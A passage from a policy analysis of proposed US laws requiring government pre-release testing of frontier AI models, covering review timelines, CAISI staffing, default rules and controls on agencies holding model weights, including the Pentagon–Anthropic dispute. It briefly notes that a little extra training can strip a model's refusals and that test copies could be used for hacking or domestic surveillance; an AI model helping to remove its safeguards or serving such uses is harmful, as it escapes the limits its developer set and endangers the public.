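**Open models.** A developer can't recall weights once it has published them, so a review has to come first. The House text treats releasing an existing model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require reassessing its risks. That is sensible, because a model that was safe enough behind filters may not be safe once anyone can retrain it. Khan adds that the developer of an open model can't observe incidents after release, so reporting rules hardly work for it. These are good reasons to give open releases a longer review. The risk of theft is also a weaker objection to government custody here, because the weights will soon be public.

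**Foreign models.** S. 2938 would cover a foreign company that sells its model in the United States, but not an American cloud company that hosts someone else's. The Senate text defines deployment as something a covered developer does, and a host that neither owns nor modifies the model isn't a covered developer. The Trump administration considered several ways of dealing with Chinese models, including a licence requirement and a rule that American hosts guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation prevailed, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, MeriTalk reports. None of these measures would get a model tested before its developer published it. A mandate would therefore delay American models but not some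 Chinese ones, an objection that becomes more serious with each extra week of review.

A review that starts a fixed number of days before release doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally, because there is no release date. The review could instead start when the company first lets staff use the model for ordinary work, with limits on what the model may do until the screening is over. Outside testing complicates the choice of starting point. S. 2938 counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, so a company that lent a model to a private tester as a precaution, before complying with the bill, might break the law. The FRONTIER Act exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and any mandate should include the same exemption.

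**Modified models.** The American AI Security Act would require another review after a substantial modification. Developers change their models constantly, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Giving a model a command line can make it much more dangerous without changing its weights. The House definition covers this case well because it includes changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as new features or a new fine-tuning service. It less clearly covers a model that has the same features but has become better at hacking through further training. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. These could require a short review, limited to what has changed, whenever a model gains new tools or improves noticeably on the screening test. They should compare each version with the last one the agency fully reviewed, so that a developer can't avoid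 review by making a series of small changes.

### Three reviews at once

Anthropic released models on 1, 22 and 28 September 2026. If the law had required a 30-day review before each release, the reviews would have begun on 2, 23 and 29 August, and on 30 August the agency would have been testing three models from one developer. With longer reviews, all three would have overlapped for weeks.

The average number of reviews open at once is the number of releases a year multiplied by the length of a review in years. The table applies this to five developers, about the number at the American frontier. If each released two models a year, they would submit 10 in total, roughly the rate Belfield expected of frontier training runs in 2024. The figure of 180 models a year assumes that each developer releases three models every month, the number Anthropic released in September. This is surely too high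 for a normal year, so it serves as an upper estimate.

| Length of review | Days on which all three Anthropic reviews overlap | Average open: 10 releases a year | 30 a year | 180 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 10.4 |
| 30 days | 3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 14.8 |
| 45 days | 18 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 22.2 |
| 60 days | 33 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 29.6 |

These are averages, and companies tend to launch models in clusters, so the agency would need enough capacity for busier periods. But related models can share a review. If one is a smaller version of another, testers could study the stronger model closely and check the weaker one in a few days.

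Which releases the law covers affects the workload more than how long each review lasts. Doubling the review from 30 to 60 days doubles the workload, but going from 10 covered releases a year to 180 multiplies it by 18.

### Staff and money

IFP calculates that CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 budget year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AISI. The loan covered 2025 and 2026, so the lower figure may be closer to what CAISI has now. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff.

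CAISI's current headcount isn't public, but IFP's cost model allows a rough estimate. It assumes about $350,000 a year for each post, adds 10% for overheads, and then adds 18% of that total for contracts and computing. On those assumptions $15 million pays for:

15,000,000 ÷ (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 33 people

With $10 million, CAISI could employ 22 people. In IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI, about a quarter of the spending on its main tasks goes to monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. The same share today would fund six to nine people. If a review takes a team of four, CAISI could run one or two at a time, but in late August Anthropic alone would have needed three at once.

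CAISI's record is a little more encouraging. It had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if most of them came after its first agreements in August 2024. But it may have used short tests or had help from other agencies, so the record doesn't show that it could do two deep reviews a month.

More money would help a good deal. At IFP's rates, a team of four working for 30 days costs about $150,000, so 30 reviews a year would cost $4.5 million and 180 would cost $27 million. The White House has requested $27 million for all of CAISI's work in 2027, which also includes developing tests and standards. A pending House bill would provide $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP estimates that a fully equipped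 centre would cost $84 million.

Recruitment may be harder to fix, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged the difficulty at the same hearing. CAISI has also lost a series of directors. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. That would be a significant loss for a centre with perhaps 30 staff. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the head of NIST was running it on an acting basis.

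Warner's July bill and the American AI Security Act would give the work to the NSA instead. The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but it publishes neither its budget nor its headcount, so outsiders can't tell how many people it could spare. Congress's intelligence committees can find out, and should do so before setting a deadline.

### When the agency is late

American law already has both kinds of default for when a review deadline passes without a decision. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may go ahead if officials do nothing. A company with a new drug has to wait for approval even if the Food and Drug Administration misses its target date.

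The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's proposal both follow the approach used for mergers, in which a company can go ahead if the agency misses its deadline. As Khan objects, this lets more models out untested when the agency is busiest. But if companies must wait for a late review to finish, officials can block a model by doing nothing, without ever giving a reason that a court could examine. Officials also have less cause to ask for more staff, since the delay falls on the companies.

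Neither default makes up for a lasting shortage of testers. Suppose developers submit three models a month and the agency can finish reviewing two. If developers may release a model when its review runs late, about one in three models will eventually be released without a completed review. If they must wait, the queue grows by one model a month, and after a year a newly submitted model faces a wait of about six months. Extending the time limit only delays the problem. If the agency reviews models in order, it starts missing a 30-day limit after about two months and a 60-day limit after about four.

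When the agency is only occasionally late, the better default depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Some more invented numbers show this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a catastrophic flaw, an even chance that another month of testing would find it in time, and a cost of $200 million for a month's delay. Waiting is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than:

$200 million ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $40 billion

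A serious cyberattack might well cost less than that, while a pandemic would cost far more. This supports different defaults for different models. Most could go ahead when the deadline passed. A model that had scored high on the screening test for biological weapons, or whose developer planned to publish the weights, would have to wait for one fixed extension. After that, the government would need a judge's order to delay it further.

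### Evidence that would settle the length

Nobody has published a good reason for choosing 21, 30, 45 or 60 days. CAISI and the UK AISI probably have the records needed to find one. For each past evaluation, they could list the day access first worked properly, the hours staff spent, the day of each serious finding, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. They could also list the flaws other people found in the two months after release. Some flaws will be found only after release however long a review lasts, as Anthropic learned with Fable.

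Future reviews could supply better evidence with little extra work. Testers would record their verdict on days 10, 20 and 30, and would keep testing a sample of models after release, until day 60 of the review. If the verdicts rarely changed after day 20, Congress could set a short limit and spend the money saved on more teams. If testers kept finding serious dangers in the second month, 30 days would be too short for the riskiest models. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A statute could require CAISI to publish these timings even when the findings are classified.

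## What may the government do with the weights, and who checks it?

An agency that holds a model for testing can also use it in its own operations. Suppose the NSA receives the weights of an unreleased model and finds that the model breaks into a realistic practice network in 40 of 50 attempts. If the testers' colleagues wanted to read a foreign ministry's email, they would only have to use the same software on the ministry's network. They could do this without paying for a subscription, and the developer would probably never find out.

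The agency could also get around the developer's limits on the model. A little extra training can remove a model's refusals, and a usage policy is a contract term that a testing agency may never have accepted. Domestic spying is the most worrying use. US agencies already buy Americans' location records from data brokers, and a model could sift through far more of them than human analysts can.

An official who wanted to help a rival company could let its engineers query the unreleased model and train their own model on the answers. An official with a grudge against the developer could prolong the tests, leak a bad result, or announce a danger based on classified evidence that the developer could not see and so could not rebut.

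Secret arrangements have spread in this way before. From 1945, American telegraph companies gave copies of international telegrams to military codebreakers and later to the NSA, under a programme called SHAMROCK. The codebreakers at first wanted to find foreign governments' messages, but by the early 1970s NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month, and the agency was searching intercepted messages for the names of antiwar activists. SHAMROCK ended in 1975 as Congress investigated. There is no public evidence that an agency has misused a model it received for testing, but such misuse could stay hidden, as SHAMROCK did for 30 years.

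### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones. If it finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, it can keep the flaw secret and exploit it, or tell the software's maker, who will repair it for everyone, including the NSA's targets. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the agency's defensive arm into a separate body. The NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive arms in 2016, though it created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

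A process called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs the choice. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, it works roughly like this:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat run by the NSA.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board from ten departments and agencies weighs how many people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying. The board votes if it has to.
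4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, within seven working days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision each year.

The intelligence director's office reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws this way in 2023, including ten they had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not publish how many they were still keeping secret. One of the stolen NSA tools used in the WannaCry attack exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly used for about five years before warning Microsoft.

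A capable model would strain this process. If testers ran one for a month and it found 300 flaws, that would be nearly eight times as many as agencies disclosed in all of 2023, and the board could hardly debate each one. The process also covers only flaws, and no similar board decides whether the NSA may keep or use the model that found them.

Congress could require the NSA to tell software makers about every flaw it finds in their products during a compulsory test. Without such a rule, a law meant to protect American networks could give the government more ways to break into them. With the rule, the agency would lose some useful flaws, but it could still look for others with models it had built or bought.

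### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over what the government could do with a model. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security customers, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

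In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two statutes.

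Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She noted the undisputed fact that Anthropic cannot access its model once it is running on national-security systems. She also cited an email sent to Anthropic the day after the designation became final, in which the official who had called the company an unacceptable threat said the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

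On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send altered updates, according to a law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic said in public. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

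On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the court had apparently not ruled on it by early December. The full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one too.

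Lin's ruling also still stands, although a related case was before another appeals court in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from its contracts under one statute but not the other, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

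This dispute shows how little a developer may know about what happens to its model on government systems. Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. The dispute was about a product the government had bought, so it is not evidence that testers misuse models.

The dispute also gives the government a reason to want the weights that is unrelated to testing. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backed the government in the D.C. case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is itself an operational risk. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint that discusses openly published models, concludes that a government with the weights no longer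 depends on the supplier's policies. A law that required delivery of the weights but set no limits on their use could give the Pentagon much of what Anthropic had refused to sell it.

### The reply

Supporters of delivery point out that the government already holds things more dangerous than model weights. The Energy Department has nuclear weapon designs, and a federal laboratory in Atlanta keeps one of the world's two official stocks of smallpox. The tax authority has records of nearly everyone's income, and Congress tightened the rules on those records in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use them against its enemies. In each case, Congress let the government keep what it held but restricted how officials could use it.

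These examples are better evidence about possession than about use. The smallpox virus wouldn't help the scientists who guard it with their daily work, whereas a good hacking model would be useful to a signals intelligence agency every day. Tax files are a closer comparison, because politicians are tempted to look at them.

Leaving the weights with developers also concentrates power. Hatheway objects that the public now relies on a few executives to make decisions that affect everyone, and reports that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. The America First Policy Institute argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Executives could also misuse a model, and no inspector general or public-records law would expose them.

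This is a good argument for public rules but a weaker one for government custody, because a law can restrain a company without giving anyone else a copy of the weights. Hatheway herself thinks replacing the executives with intelligence officials influenced by large technology companies would be no improvement. A government can also arrest people and wage war, so its misuse of a model could do more harm than a company's.

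In practice, agencies can usually buy the models they want. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers in May, according to The Vanguard USA, a news site. A test copy is useful for operations mainly when the developer has not yet released the model or has refused to allow the agency's intended use, so limits on test copies matter most in those two cases.

### Which agency should hold them?

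| Host | Independence | Clearances and facilities | Technical skill | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (CAISI) | Under a cabinet secretary | Some, partly through other agencies | Experienced at testing models, but few staff | The department promotes US industry and controls its exports |
| Energy | Under a cabinet secretary | Laboratories with classified computers | Best on nuclear weapons | It develops AI of its own |
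| NSA | Under the Defense Secretary | Extensive | Best on cyberattack | It uses hacking tools itself |
| A new board | Depends on how easily a president can dismiss members | None at first | None at first | Members may come from AI companies |

None of these would be reliably independent of the president. After Trump's February order, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had set up as an independent body, told their staff to stop using Anthropic's products. Lin ruled that both had acted unlawfully. The Commerce Department also took steps to comply, but Lin found that it had made no final decision. A new board whose members serve fixed terms might resist a little longer, but Trump has dismissed members of several independent commissions.

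The NSA has the most obvious conflict of interest because it reports to Hegseth, who tried to cut Anthropic off from the defence industry. The American AI Security Act would require Anthropic to give the agency access to its unreleased models, and even a fair test would look suspicious.

Splitting the work among agencies would reduce the danger. CAISI could decide which models to test. If a classified test needed a copy of the weights, an Energy Department laboratory could hold it, since the laboratories know about weapons and breaking into foreign networks is not their mission. The NSA would send specialists and design the cyber tests, but could not take the weights away. A board could approve each request for a copy and read the logs, which would need far fewer staff than testing. The process would be slower because three agencies would have to coordinate, and the specialists would still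 return to the NSA knowing what the model could do.

### Controls on the agency

A stated purpose is the simplest control. If a statute allows officials to use weights only to evaluate named dangers, the agency's lawyers have a text to apply and a whistleblower can point to a clear breach. The control fails if officials can stretch the purpose. An official could describe hacking a real foreign ministry as a more realistic test of cyber ability, so the law should limit tests to networks whose owners have agreed. The law should also address sharing with allies. Conner lists as an open question whether the administration's unpublished framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

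If the law banned operational use without a separate contract, the agency would need the agreement of the developer, who could refuse or set terms. But since January 2026 Pentagon policy has required an "any lawful use" clause in contracts for AI services, and refusing the clause can hurt a developer, as it did Anthropic. In a war, a president would also want an exception to the ban. Congress would do better to write a narrow one that expires after a few weeks than to let officials improvise.

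Logs let others check whether the agency kept to the plan. FBI staff, for example, must record their searches of a large store of intercepted messages. Government auditors used those records to find misuse, but only after the searches had taken place. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, some of them for protesters and political donors.

A developer could not read full logs of a classified test, but it could see how much computing the agency used. Suppose an approved plan has 30 tasks with 50 attempts each, and each attempt takes two hours on a machine with eight chips. The plan needs:

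30 × 50 × 2 × 8 = 24,000 chip-hours

If the meters show 60,000 chip-hours, someone has probably used the model for something else. But a single two-hour break-in takes 16 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the planned total. Usage totals could therefore expose large-scale surveillance but not a single secret operation. A security-cleared auditor from outside the agency would have to read the full logs to find one.

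Deletion is hard to prove, because nobody can show that no copy of a file remains. The agency can make it more credible by keeping the weights encrypted on numbered drives, then destroying the key and the drives in front of an inspector. The rule has to cover versions the agency has retrained and any smaller model it has trained on the original's answers. Otherwise the agency will still have the model's capabilities after it deletes the original weights. The agency must still keep its logs. In 2005 the CIA destroyed videotapes of its interrogations, which were the best evidence of what its officers had done.

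Inspectors general work inside agencies and can read classified files. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress of 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance, sometimes to spy on their partners. A few were discovered only because the employee confessed. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued.

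The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, so a president can't silence it as easily. It could check that the agency's inventory, logs and deletion records match. But it can't sue for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, which is how an agency would probably describe the uses critics fear most.

An agency could regularly report to Congress how many models it received, retained and deleted, and how many times it used them outside the plan. A pending Senate bill, S. 5601, would give the defence secretary seven days to tell the Armed Services committees after a large AI supplier reported an acute security risk, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill covers suppliers' incidents, but Congress could apply the same deadline to misuse by officials. The seven days should start when an outside auditor finds misuse, because such reports fail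 if the agency decides for itself what counts as misuse.

A developer also needs a way to contest a finding that its model or its conduct is dangerous. The Anthropic cases show how much depends on the statute's wording. Lin and the D.C. Circuit considered largely the same facts, but the statute before Lin concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and read ambiguity in the government's favour. The court also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow required notice procedures was harmless. Lawfare, an online legal publication, quotes a clause that bars review "in any Federal court" when the government limits disclosure of its determination, but argues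 that Anthropic had several ways around the clause.

For test results, Congress could require notice, let lawyers with clearances see the evidence, and require judges to set aside any finding the agency reached without following the procedure. These protections would not help a developer that didn't know its weights had been misused.

Criminal penalties can deter individuals. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the tax authority, to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. Existing law punishes officials who disclose trade secrets, but an official who runs a model for the wrong purpose may have disclosed nothing, so Congress would need to create a new offence to cover that misuse. Penalties deter much less when the misuse is official policy, because the prosecutors work for the same president as the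 officials involved, and the president can also issue pardons. Letting the developer sue the agency for a fixed sum per violation would give someone outside the executive branch a reason to pursue the case.

### How inspectors do it elsewhere

Nuclear inspection is the best-tested example of outsiders checking a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires countries to declare their nuclear material, then measures it, seals containers and installs cameras. In 1992 its inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But before 1991 they missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, part of it at a site they regularly visited, because they mainly checked what Iraq had declared. The agency has since sought wider access.

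Weights are harder to track than plutonium. If someone removes two kilograms of metal, the scales show a shortage, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors would have to account for the machines and drives instead, by sealing them and filming the room. They would also need the right to visit the agency's other computer rooms, or they would repeat the mistake made in Iraq before 1991, when nuclear inspectors checked only what the government had declared and missed its secret weapons program. An intelligence agency would strongly resist such visits.

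Weapons contracting offers a precedent for letting officials examine a company's secrets without giving them free use of those secrets. Pentagon inspectors check parts and processes at the contractor's factory. When a contractor delivers technical data that it developed at its own expense, it can usually mark the data "limited rights". Officials may then use the data within the government but, with some exceptions, may not give it to a competitor or have someone else manufacture from it. Model weights could carry a similar marking, but it would have to be stricter because many developers worry about use within the government itself.

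Inspectors who stay at one site for a long time can grow too close to the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves its resident inspectors to another power plant after seven years. Auditors stationed at a testing agency should probably move sooner, because they would share an employer, and perhaps a future career, with the officials they watch.

### Evidence that would change minds

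Critics mainly fear misuse that nobody notices, so the best way to persuade them would be to test the overseers. The Government Accountability Office could arrange 20 staged violations over a year without telling the inspectors. For example, a trusted insider might copy a file to an unlisted drive, run a task outside the plan on a practice network, or keep a retrained version past its deletion date. If the inspectors caught all 20, their true detection rate would very likely be above 86%. If they caught 12, the testing agency should not receive more weights until someone had fixed the gaps. The trial could use an openly published model to avoid putting any company's secrets at risk.

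Supporters of custody should change their minds if an audit found that a test copy had been used in a real operation, or if an agency refused to show its logs to a cleared inspector. They should also reconsider if the NSA refused to promise to report the flaws it found during tests, because that would suggest it wanted the models partly for its own use.

If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, a developer can openly refuse a use without counting as a supply-chain risk, and limits in contracts become more credible. If the September ruling stands, a company that insists on such limits risks losing all its defence business, so any limits on test copies would have to be in the statute.
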